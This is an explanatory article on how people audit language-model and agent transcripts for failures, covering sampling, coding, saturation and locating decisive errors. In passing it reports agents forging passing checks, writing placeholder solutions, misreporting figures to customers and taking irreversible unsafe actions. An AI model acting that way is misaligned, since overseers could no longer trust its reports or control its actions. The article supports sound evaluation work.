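# Human error analysis of language model failures

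## What error analysis is and what a score leaves out

In error analysis of language models, people read a model's outputs, write down what went wrong, work out why, and sort the failures into types they can count. Developers use it to decide what to fix, and researchers and auditors use it to explain test results. The method is older than language models and borrows from sociology and machine translation research.

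In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied how three language models handled customer-service requests on τ-bench, a test in which a second model plays the customer. The test gave full marks to one simulated airline conversation that shows the kind of problem error analysis deals with. The customer asked the assistant, Mistral-Large-3, to move a booking from basic economy to economy. The assistant quoted a price difference of $69 without looking up the economy fare, and the customer agreed to pay that amount from a gift card. When the assistant made the change, the booking system took $209 from the card. The assistant's next message listed the $209 in a price breakdown, and the customer went on to ask about baggage.

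The assistant passed because a program found that the airline's database at the end of the conversation matched the state the test's designers had specified: economy cabin, a new passenger name, three checked bags, and payment from the right gift card. The scoring rule could also include facts that the assistant must tell the customer, but the designers had listed none for this task. A fail would hardly have been more informative, since an assistant that cancelled the booking by mistake would have received the same mark. A developer needs to know that the assistant asked for consent to a price it had never checked, and neither a pass nor a fail would show this.

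### Failures, transcripts and judges

A failure is an output or course of action that does not do what the task, the user or a stated rule required. The $209 charge is a failure by that definition, regardless of the test result, because the customer had agreed to a different amount and the airline's policy required explicit confirmation.

The assistant in the example is an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a flight search or a booking system and choosing its own next steps. The transcript, also called a trace or a log, is the full record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's messages, any visible reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. Transcripts can be very long. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts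 the length of a novel.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may say in its last message that it booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. In the gift-card case, the outcome was as expected, but the price quoted at one point in the transcript did not match the price charged at another.

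An automated score is any number produced without a person reading the output, such as a test result, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, or a grade from another model. A language model used for grading is called an automated judge. It receives a transcript with instructions on what to look for and returns a verdict, usually with reasons.

Error analysis produces descriptions, explanations and counts of failures. In the gift-card case, the description is that the customer agreed to $69 and paid $209. The explanation is that the assistant didn't look up the fare before asking for consent, so the real price appeared only with the charge. For the counts, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline conversations that had passed the test but that an automated judge had flagged. Mistral-Large-3 accounted for 63 of them. It misreported data in 27, misstated the airline's policy in 25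 and broke the policy in 23, and one conversation could contain several errors. GPT-5 accounted for 32. It broke the policy in 13 and misreported data in only 2. Mistral-Large-3 therefore needs help reading out figures correctly, while GPT-5 needs firmer limits on what it may do, and neither need can be inferred from their success rates of 40% and 60%.

The categories look different when the transcripts come from real users. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports that the most common failure in its sample was misinterpretation, where the model answered a different question from the one the user meant. This happened in 15 conversations, a third of all failures. In another 10, repeated attempts never led to a usable result, and 7 contained factual errors. Most of the failures could be recognized only by reading the transcript alongside the user's own note on how things had turned out. One user complained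 that the model "made more complicated code than necessary", a fault that tests can miss. Users did not always spot false statements, so 7 is a lower bound on the number of conversations with factual errors.

### What a pass rate discards

A pass rate measures how often an agent fails, but not why. When the AI Security Institute reviewed its cybersecurity transcripts, it found that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several other agents gave up on difficult tasks, declaring them unsolvable with the information provided. All of these lower a pass rate just as a lack of skill would, but a refusal is weak evidence about whether the model could have done the task.

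A score also doesn't reflect how bad a failure was. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a branch of a code repository. Both receive a zero. Successful runs can also differ in ways the score doesn't reflect. An agent may fix a bug because it understood the code or because it found the finished patch in the project's history.

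### Where the practice comes from

The reading part of the method comes from sociology, where Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out grounded theory in 1967. In this approach, researchers build categories and explanations from their material instead of starting with a theory and testing it. The counting part has long been used in machine translation. Vilar, Xu and colleagues (2006) observed in *Error Analysis of Statistical Machine Translation Output* that automated scores such as BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, help in comparing systems but cannot identify a system's main source of errors. So they classified the errors by hand, under headings such as missing words, word order and incorrect words. Their English-to-Spanish system had a BLEU score of 48.6 on edited parliamentary speeches. By hand count, 33.9% of its errors were words in the wrong form, with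 verb tense alone making up 15.1%, so a team improving the system would know to work on Spanish verbs. From Spanish to English, wrong forms fell to 9.9%, and the largest problem was choosing a word with the wrong meaning.

This was one of the first taxonomies of translation errors, according to *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Translation researchers still classify errors this way. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) combines two older error typologies and gives every error a severity score. The practice spread unevenly to neighbouring fields. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) found that papers on text-generating systems tended to underreport the systems' errors.

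Developers of language-model products have since adopted error analysis, reading their systems' transcripts to learn what to test for. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation and say its note-taking step comes from qualitative research. They argue that a team that skips the reading ends up with generic metrics unconnected to how its own product fails.

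### The stages of an audit

A full audit runs through nine stages.

1. The auditors choose which transcripts to read, since they can seldom read them all.
2. Reviewers, the people who read and judge, go through each transcript and write free notes on what went wrong and where, with no categories fixed beforehand (open coding).
3. They group the notes into failure categories, give each a name and a definition, and organise the set into a taxonomy.
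4. They rate the severity of each failure, meaning how much harm or loss of use it causes, separately from its type.
5. They check for benchmark defects: faults in a test's question, reference answer, environment or grading that make its score wrong.
6. Two or more reviewers label the same transcripts independently, measure their agreement with a statistic such as kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), and settle their differences through adjudication.
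7. The auditors look for mistakes that reviewers make systematically, which agreement alone will not expose.
8. They pass part of the reading to automated judges and use the human labels to correct the judges' counts.
9. They report the failures with their numbers and uncertainties, so that someone can act on them.

Auditors rarely work through these steps in a single pass. Husain and Shankar advise going back to the transcripts until further ones reveal no new kinds of failure and don't change the existing categories.

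### What scores do and what people do

Anthropic sorts graders by what they are good for. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they fail valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. Automated judges can grade free-form output, but they cost more than code, vary from run to run, and need to be calibrated against human graders. Human graders are Anthropic's "gold standard", though they are slow and expensive. Automated scores can be used to cover every transcript, leaving people to notice problems that nobody had listed and judge them in context.

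Better tests could in theory make human review unnecessary, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt this would work in practice, because even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find on a long task. After reading the gift-card case, a programmer could easily add a check that the amount charged equals the amount agreed, but someone has to see the need for that check first.

How much of the noticing has to be done by people is less clear than the division suggests. An automated judge, GPT-5, first flagged the $209 charge. People had contributed beforehand by giving the judge its list of error types, which included ignoring a constraint set by the user. When Cao and colleagues read the 131 conversations by hand, they also found faults in the test itself. For example, some simulated customers confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the assistant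 no turn in which to make the booking, and none of the judge's error types described this.

People also find transcripts hard to review. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of recorded chatbot conversations, reports that reviewing even one transcript thoroughly can take extensive research and is often feasible only with help from AI. If so, the term "gold standard" describes how human judgement is used in evaluation more than how reliable it is.

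Automated scoring and human error analysis are often used in sequence. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) evaluated a model on 1,500 cases with an automated judge, then had people inspect the 81 that scored below 0.8. A substantial fraction of these were not failures. The model had worded its answer differently from the reference, or given more or less detail. The real errors included omitted repairs and wrong parts, and no one type dominated. Because people inspected only the low-scoring cases, they could find answers that were scored too low but not failures among the other 1,419.

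### An invented airline

In a similar, invented example, an airline has 2,000 recorded conversations between customers and its support assistant. The assistant can search flights, change bookings and issue refunds under a written policy. An automated judge evaluated every transcript against the policy, passing 1,700 and flagging 300, so the pass rate is 85%.

The number of actual failures is still unknown. It equals the 300 flags, minus the false alarms, plus any failures the judge missed in the 1,700 conversations it passed. If the judge missed failures in just 1% of those, that would add 17 conversations. The conversation of a customer who agreed to $69 and paid $209 could have been flagged or passed, depending on whether the judge compared the two amounts. The 85% score also doesn't show what the failures are, which of them cost customers money, or whether a fault in the judge's instructions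 caused some of the flags. At ten minutes a transcript, one reviewer would need 50 hours to read the flagged conversations and about 333 hours to read all 2,000.

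## Choosing which outputs to read

Auditors can read every transcript if there are few enough. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes reading 900 by hand, typically tens of thousands of tokens long. Most audits have more transcripts or less time. The annotators for *Counsel* (2026), who checked errors that automated judges had flagged, spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service transcript and 30 on each coding transcript. At 20 minutes each, reading the invented airline's 2,000 conversations would take 667 hours, twice the earlier estimate. Auditors therefore usually read a sample, and how they choose it determines what they can conclude.

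### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so auditors can use the failure rate in the sample to estimate the rate in the full set. If 12 of 100 randomly chosen airline conversations contain a misquoted price, the best estimate for all 2,000 is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 20%. Random selection can also turn up failures that nobody suspected, because it doesn't depend on what auditors expect to find.

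The arithmetic assumes that each transcript is independent evidence, which is often untrue of language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that when the numbers in a maths problem varied, a model's wrong answers clustered on particular values. Similarly, 100 transcripts from ten attempts at each of ten tasks may reveal little beyond the quirks of those tasks. Auditors who have several attempts at each task do better to spread their sample across as many tasks as possible.

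### Reading only the failures

Reading only the 300 flagged conversations would miss any failures among the 1,700 that passed. A random sample of 100 would include both kinds, but at the airline's pass rate, only about 15 would be flagged.

Reading only the outputs that failed can miss nearly all of a grader's mistakes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 265 patches that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that about half of the passing AI patches would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025,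 and newer ones may do better. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The number of failures a reviewer finds among passing outputs depends on what counts as a failure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service transcripts with perfect scores and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. In one very common but trivial breach, the assistant wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes worse failures that were discovered only through reading. Some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, most often on open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check to catch this.

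Reviewers also need to read successful runs for comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 debates in which a group of language models reached a wrong answer with 500 in which the group was right. Automated labelling found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, while persisting with a wrong framing after someone had corrected it appeared in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. A reviewer who read only the failed debates would find reasoning errors in about a third of them and could easily blame those errors for the wrong answers.

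### Stratified samples

Stratified sampling divides the transcripts into groups, such as score bands, lengths or task types, and takes a set number from each. *Harness-Bench* (2026) used this design for agents running under different control software. It took 80 runs from each combination of model and software: 20 with full marks and, where there were enough, 20 each with a score of zero, a score below 0.8 and a score from 0.8 up to full marks. Each band included at least two runs of every task type when available.

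Sampling small groups more heavily provides enough readings to draw conclusions about them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items, with 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains only two defective items. If a grader misses one, its measured detection rate falls by 50 percentage points.

The disadvantage is that the raw number of failures in the sample no longer estimates the overall failure rate. If the airline's auditors read 50 flagged and 50 passed conversations, each flagged conversation has a 1 in 6 chance of selection and each passed one a 1 in 34 chance, so failures will be heavily overrepresented among the 100. *Harness-Bench* kept the selection probability of every run, which allows auditors to estimate the overall rate by weighting the sample.

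### Following warning signs

Targeted sampling selects transcripts that look suspicious. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of what to look for. Successful runs with very few steps may have used an unintended shortcut. Runs that hit a token limit, or came close to a limit on messages, may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task. The list also includes tool errors, scores just above or below the pass mark, and agents that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. Tasks with mixed results on repeated attempts are especially useful, because a reviewer can compare a passing run with a failing one and look for where they diverged.

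Dubois and colleagues combine this with random sampling and with sampling across scores and lengths. To cover more transcripts, they suggest reading some in full and only the start and end of others. When a specific moment is of interest, reading five turns on either side of it can be more useful than reading the whole conversation.

Reviewing the outputs most likely to be wrong can save a lot of work. *EviSearch* (2026) tested a system that fills in tables of clinical-trial data and flags cells where its two extraction agents disagree. The flagged cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, whereas reviewing the same number of cells at random would have raised it to 93.0%. But errors were about two and a half times as common in the flagged cells as in the whole table, so using their error rate to estimate the table's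 would have given a figure that was much too high. The other 60% of the errors were in unflagged cells, so reviewing only the flagged ones would miss them.

A targeted sample can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, because its transcripts were chosen for a sign that is related to failure, usually to an unknown degree. It also misses failures that don't show that sign. Dubois and colleagues tried to find refusals in cybersecurity transcripts by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but manual review showed that models refused in many other ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the words. Signals based on the shape of a run also miss some failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an agent that leaves out a required step produces ordinary text and tool calls,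 so the run looks much like any other. User complaints miss whatever users don't report. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, therefore advise including some random transcripts in every batch.

### Letting early findings choose

In theoretical sampling, a technique from grounded theory, researchers use early findings to choose which cases to read next. A reviewer who has seen an airline's assistant misquote three fares might read conversations about baggage fees and seat upgrades to learn whether it misquotes all prices or only fares. The reviewer might then look for fare changes that the assistant quoted correctly, to see what it did differently. This method tests the boundaries and likely causes of a category, but it can't measure how common the category is because the reviewer deliberately chose cases related to it.

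In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared theoretical sampling with other methods, using a system in which language models, rather than people, read transcripts and build the categories. On coding transcripts, choosing each batch based on the categories found so far produced fewer categories supported by only a few cases, but took more batches than random selection to reach the stopping point. No method was consistently best, and Lu and colleagues kept random sampling as their default. Human readers may benefit more from theoretical sampling because they can follow a specific hunch, but the comparison gives no reason to replace random selection with it.

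### How many transcripts are enough

If a type of failure occurs in a fraction *p* of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of *n* transcripts contains no examples of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, that chance is 55% for a sample of 30 and 13% for a sample of 100. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a reviewer would need to read 149 transcripts, which takes about 50 hours at 20 minutes each.

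| Share of transcripts with the failure | Chance of missing it in 30 | Chance of missing it in 100 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the failure whenever it appears. If a failure occurs in 2% of transcripts but the reviewer notices it only 70% of the time, its effective frequency is 1.4%, and the number of transcripts to read rises from 149 to 213.

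The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If the airline's auditors read 100 random conversations from the 1,700 that passed and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate among the passes is below about 3%, which still allows for around 50 missed failures.

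The Good-Turing estimate gives the share of further failures likely to be of types reviewers have not yet seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). Suppose reviewers have sorted 100 randomly chosen failures by type, and six are the only example of their type. The estimate is that about 6% of further failures will be of new types. To see why, suppose one of the 100, picked at random, had been read last. It would have been of a new type only if it were one of those six, and the chance of that is 6%.

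The estimate is rough at this sample size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*N*), where *N* is the sample size. For 100 failures and 95% confidence, this limit is 52 percentage points. The error will usually be much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of types. Still, the estimate is based on only six one-offs, and another 100 failures might easily include three or ten. The result also depends on how finely reviewers divide the types, because splitting a category creates more one-offs. The 6% of future failures estimated to be of unseen types could all belong to one type or be spread across a dozen.

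To measure how quickly categories appear in practice, Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their 3,211 failed debates and counted how many of the 26 detailed failure labels each sample contained. Samples of 50 debates contained all six broad categories and, on average, 80.8% of the detailed labels. That average rose to 91.9% with 200 debates, 95.4% with 500 and 99.2% with 2,000. Applying the formula above to their published count for each label predicts 83%, 91% and 94% for samples of 50, 200 and 500, so the last labels appeared about as slowly as chance would produce. Some labels were rare, with misread tool output appearing in only 14 debates and the rarest label in one.

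This task was easier than a first audit because the labels already existed and each debate usually had several of them. A person who starts without categories and notes only one failure per transcript would probably need to read more transcripts.

### Stopping at saturation

Many auditors read until nothing new turns up, a point called saturation, rather than fixing a number beforehand. This is a sensible way to allocate effort but weak evidence that the list of failure types is complete. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 transcripts in a row with nothing new show only that unseen types occur in less than about 10% of transcripts. If unseen types occurred in 3% of the airline's conversations, a stretch of 30 would still contain none of them 40% of the time. The risk is greater for a reviewer who stops at the first such stretch, because it has many chances to occur by luck.

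How many transcripts auditors read also depends on how strict their stopping rule is. Lu and colleagues' system worked in batches of 30 transcripts and stopped when new categories made up less than a fifth of the changes to its list in two consecutive batches. In three example runs, this took three, four and six batches, or 90 to 180 transcripts. Lowering the threshold to a tenth added an average of seven batches with one of the models, or about 210 transcripts.

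Even saturated lists were incomplete, covering 74%, 75% and 91% of the failure types that human experts had identified in three other sets of transcripts. An automated judge decided what counted as covered, and two human checkers found it somewhat too strict, so the true coverage may be higher. The human lists also had gaps. The checkers reviewed 17 categories that had no human counterpart, and both judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. Saturation therefore means that one reader, using one approach, has stopped noticing new things, and a second reader may still find more.

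The most common advice on sample size comes from *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), which recommends reading at least 100 transcripts, and more if the reviewer has not yet reached saturation. Jarmak calls the figure "an unmeasured protocol choice", but 100 is enough for a first pass because a random sample of that size will almost certainly include any failure that affects 5% of transcripts. The formula predicts that 100 of the debates would show about 23 of the 26 labels, and those are the failures a team would normally fix first.

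One hundred transcripts are too few to measure uncommon failures. If two of the 100 contain a type of failure, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The recommendation of 100 also assumes that the reviewer reads them all with an open mind. Husain and Shankar ask for this only for the first 30. An AI agent may then search the rest for similar cases, and the reviewer checks each suggestion. A search for known failures is unlikely to find a new type, and a failure that occurs in 2% of transcripts will be absent from the first 30 more often than not.

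### Rare but grave failures

Some failures matter even when they are so rare that a random sample small enough to read would probably miss them. Suppose that in two of the airline's 2,000 conversations the assistant refunded one customer's money to another customer's card. A random sample of 100 would miss both 90% of the time. But this failure can happen only where the assistant issued a refund, and a program can list those conversations from the tool calls. If there are 120, reviewers can read them all and find both cases. A targeted sample doesn't normally give the overall rate, but this one does because it includes every conversation where the failure could occur.

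When the risky group is too large to read in full, auditors can oversample it. Dubois and colleagues use the example of mental health crises, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but be critical to the assessment. If the chatbot responds badly in one crisis out of ten, the failure occurs in 0.5% of all conversations, and a reviewer would need 598 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A reviewer who sampled only crisis conversations would need 29 for the same chance.

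Auditors can target grave failures when they can tell where one might occur without relying on the model to signal it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports a safety audit in which 75% of the 65 unsafe actions were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Searching the transcripts for expressions of caution would have missed almost all of these actions. It is safer to select transcripts by what the agent did, such as deleting files, moving money or changing permissions, and to read them whether or not the run passed.

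## Reading a transcript and finding where it went wrong

After auditors choose a transcript, a reviewer reads it, marks where the run departed from what the task required, and writes a note describing what happened. It is harder to determine why it happened, and reading the transcript often isn't enough.

### What the reviewer needs to see

To judge the invented airline's assistant, a reviewer needs everything the assistant had: its full instructions, the policy in force that day, every message, and every tool call with its result. Without the tool results, the reviewer can't tell whether a wrong price came from the booking system or from the assistant. Dubois and colleagues add to this list the run's settings, such as the token limit, the available tools and any error messages. The token limit matters because an agent that stops halfway through a task may have run out of tokens rather than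 given up.

Layout matters too. *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends displaying each output in a form natural to its domain, so that a generated email looks like an email. Numbering the steps helps the reviewer say where the failure occurred.

Whether reviewers should see the reference answer depends on the task. On a research question with one correct answer, a reviewer may not realise that the run failed without seeing the reference answer. But seeing it may also lead them to expect one particular route and mark a valid alternative as an error. One compromise is for reviewers to write their notes before looking at the reference answer, then record any change of mind separately.

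### Observation and diagnosis

Suppose a customer bought a $320 basic economy ticket from the airline three days ago. The policy allows a full refund on these tickets within 24 hours of purchase and no refund after that. The transcript has six steps.

1. The customer asks whether cancelling would bring a full refund.
2. The assistant searches the policy. The search returns the correct passage, including the 24-hour limit.
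3. The assistant replies that tickets are fully refundable for seven days after purchase.
4. The customer asks the assistant to cancel.
5. The assistant cancels the ticket. The booking system confirms this and returns a refund amount of $0.
6. The assistant tells the customer that $320 will arrive within five working days.

The errors at steps 3 and 6 are linked, since the assistant ends by promising the refund it had wrongly offered earlier. A good reviewer might write:

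> At step 3, the model told the customer that the ticket was refundable for seven days. The policy has no such rule, and the search at step 2 had returned the 24-hour limit. The customer then cancelled and lost $320. The model should have said that no refund was due and asked whether the customer wanted to keep the ticket. It repeated the promise at step 6, although the booking system returned $0.

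A poor reviewer might write:

> Hallucinated refund. Retrieval failed.

The good note describes the run using only observations that a second reviewer could check against the transcript. The poor note instead gives a diagnosis, "Retrieval failed", which is wrong because the search returned the right passage. A developer who believed it would spend time repairing a search tool that worked. The poor note also omits the step and the rule in question, so nobody could later assign the failure to a category without rereading the transcript.

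Several diagnoses still fit the correct observation. The model may have overlooked the passage or reproduced a refund rule common in its training data. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar behaviour can have different internal causes, such as giving too little weight to relevant words or too much to irrelevant ones.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a form that encourages better notes. For every step, their reviewers recorded whether it contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should ideally have done. To fill in the last field, the reviewer has to name an alternative that was open to the agent at that point. If there was none, the fault may lie in the test. Filling in the form took about 14 minutes for runs averaging 8 steps and about 31 minutes for runs averaging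 33.

### Husain and Shankar's procedure

Husain and Shankar liken open coding to keeping a journal. They want an expert in the product's subject to do it, ideally one person with the final say. The expert starts by noting only the first failure in each transcript. After at least 30 transcripts, an AI agent may start suggesting similar cases for the expert to accept or reject. The expert also groups the notes into categories and keeps reading until no new kinds of failure turn up.

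*Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025), a set of notes from Husain and Shankar's course, advises reviewers to record behaviour at this stage and leave root causes for later. According to the same notes, reading 100 transcripts could take about an hour, or 36 seconds each. That may be enough for short exchanges with a chatbot but not for an agent's 33-step run.

Husain and Shankar note the first failure because early errors can cause later ones. If reviewers counted steps 3 and 6 of the airline conversation separately, they would record two failures, though one repair might remove both. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) summarises an experiment that indicates how common such knock-on failures can be. Coding agents worked through a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% when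 each bug came with a clean copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

By the same figure, about half of the later failures had some other cause, and a reviewer who noted only the first failure would miss them. Suppose the airline's assistant misreports refund amounts in 60 conversations, and 40 of these already contain an earlier failure. The reviewer would record the refund problem only 20 times. The rule therefore suits a first pass to find out what goes wrong better than it suits counting how often each failure occurs. Husain and Shankar allow reviewers to tag all independent failures if they have time.

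The reviewer should still read to the end before deciding which failure came first. Many errors become apparent only in the context of the whole transcript, as Bakshi (2025) observes in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, another set of notes from the course. In the gift-card case, the $69 quote looked unremarkable until the system charged $209.

Husain and Shankar don't derive the figure of 30, but the order of their steps suggests why the expert should read first. The agent searches for failures that the expert has described, so it needs those descriptions. A model asked to find failures unaided can miss them. In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar describes classroom demonstrations in which ChatGPT receives a faulty transcript, is asked whether the assistant was correct, and answers yes. Current models may do better, but a reviewer can't tell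 without reading some transcripts.

### The decisive error

The first error in a transcript may not have caused the final failure, because the agent may have corrected it. For example, an agent may search for the wrong booking number, notice the mistake, and search again. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between errors that the agent later corrects, the origin of the final failure, the steps that pass it on, and the step where the user sees it. In the airline conversation, the false rule originates at step 3, the cancellation at step 5 acts on it, and the customer will complain about the promise at step 6.

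Researchers define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Formally, let τ be the actual run, and let τₜ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *t*, with everything before *t* unchanged. The decisive error is the smallest *t* for which τ fails and τₜ succeeds.

The airline conversation most likely went wrong at step 3. If the assistant had stated the 24-hour limit, the customer would probably have kept the ticket. Correcting step 6 would have given the customer accurate information, but only after the ticket was gone.

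"Probably" is needed because τₜ never happened. The customer might have cancelled anyway, or the assistant might have invented another rule two messages later. A language model's output is also partly random, so correcting step 3 would change the chance of success without guaranteeing it. A claim about the decisive error is therefore counterfactual, and the transcript records only what happened.

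Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone labeling a finished transcript cannot tell whether what they labeled caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. In the group debates described earlier, for example, reasoning errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones.

Reading a transcript is more informative when the later steps only carry an earlier result forward. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a group of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. One agent retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth on one list. A second agent overlooked it and used the film just below it, so the final answer was five instead of six. Anyone can redo the comparison from the table and get six, which makes the second agent's step a convincing choice for the error even without a rerun. The airline case is less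 certain because it depends on how a customer would have reacted.

### How well people and models find it

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this search with 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. Automatically designed groups produced 126 of the runs, and hand-built groups produced the other 58, which were generally longer. Several annotators read the transcripts independently, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and resolved disagreements through discussion. They were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20%. The best automated method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

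Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the hand-built runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

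In and colleagues question whether a failed run has a single decisive step. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to begin by writing code, so they blamed different steps. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which left more room for disagreement than Who&When's format. Still, the example suggests that part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a correct run would look like, which more careful reading won't remove.

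Models have improved at the task since 2025. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and then chooses one. They tested it against seven other methods, including the three from the original study, on the full set of 184 runs. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2:

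| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in one prompt | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly halving the transcript | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The simplest method comes within three steps of the label almost as often as DeFA. DeFA finds the exact step more often, perhaps partly because the simplest method miscounts steps. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the transcripts and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built runs rose from 6% to 24%. A human reviewer using an automated suggestion should read a few steps on either side of it.

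Errors in long runs remain difficult to locate. Jiang and colleagues tried their own method with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It found the exact step where the error occurred in 40–52% of runs by automatically designed groups, but in only 22–31% of runs by hand-built groups. More capable models were not clearly better.

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), avoids the problem of uncertain human labels by inserting errors at known steps. Each of its 12,326 failed runs exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, then continues to failure after an error is inserted. On 300 of the text-based runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time, and even the single prompt found it 69.7% of the time. Clearer labels probably explain some of this improvement, but inserted errors may also be easier to spot than those agents make on their own, so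 the 80.3% is a poor guide to how often an automated diagnosis of a real failure will be right.

### Testing an explanation by rerunning

A reviewer can test some explanations with little effort. *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* suggests trying to reproduce a failure with a single question. If the airline's assistant still gives the seven-day rule when asked only whether a three-day-old basic economy ticket is refundable, the earlier conversation isn't the cause. If it answers correctly, the reviewer can supply the real conversation up to the faulty message and see what the assistant says next.

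A fuller test is to edit the suspected step and let the run continue. Ma and colleagues automated this for agents doing web research. A model proposed an explanation for each failed attempt and rewrote a plan or instruction to match. The agents then resumed from that point three times for each edit. The explanation counted as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two runs but succeeded in fewer than two and made slight progress at most. Edits that brought real progress without success went into an intermediate category, and everything else was inconclusive.

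Across three sets of web tasks, 234 tests validated 49 explanations, partly validated 16, refuted 46 and left 123 inconclusive. One refuted explanation was that an agent had failed to find a data file, when the agent had already opened it. When told to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. In one inconclusive case, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. All the explanations came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reading transcripts. A careful person or a current model might do better, but the tests refuted almost as many of these explanations as they fully validated.

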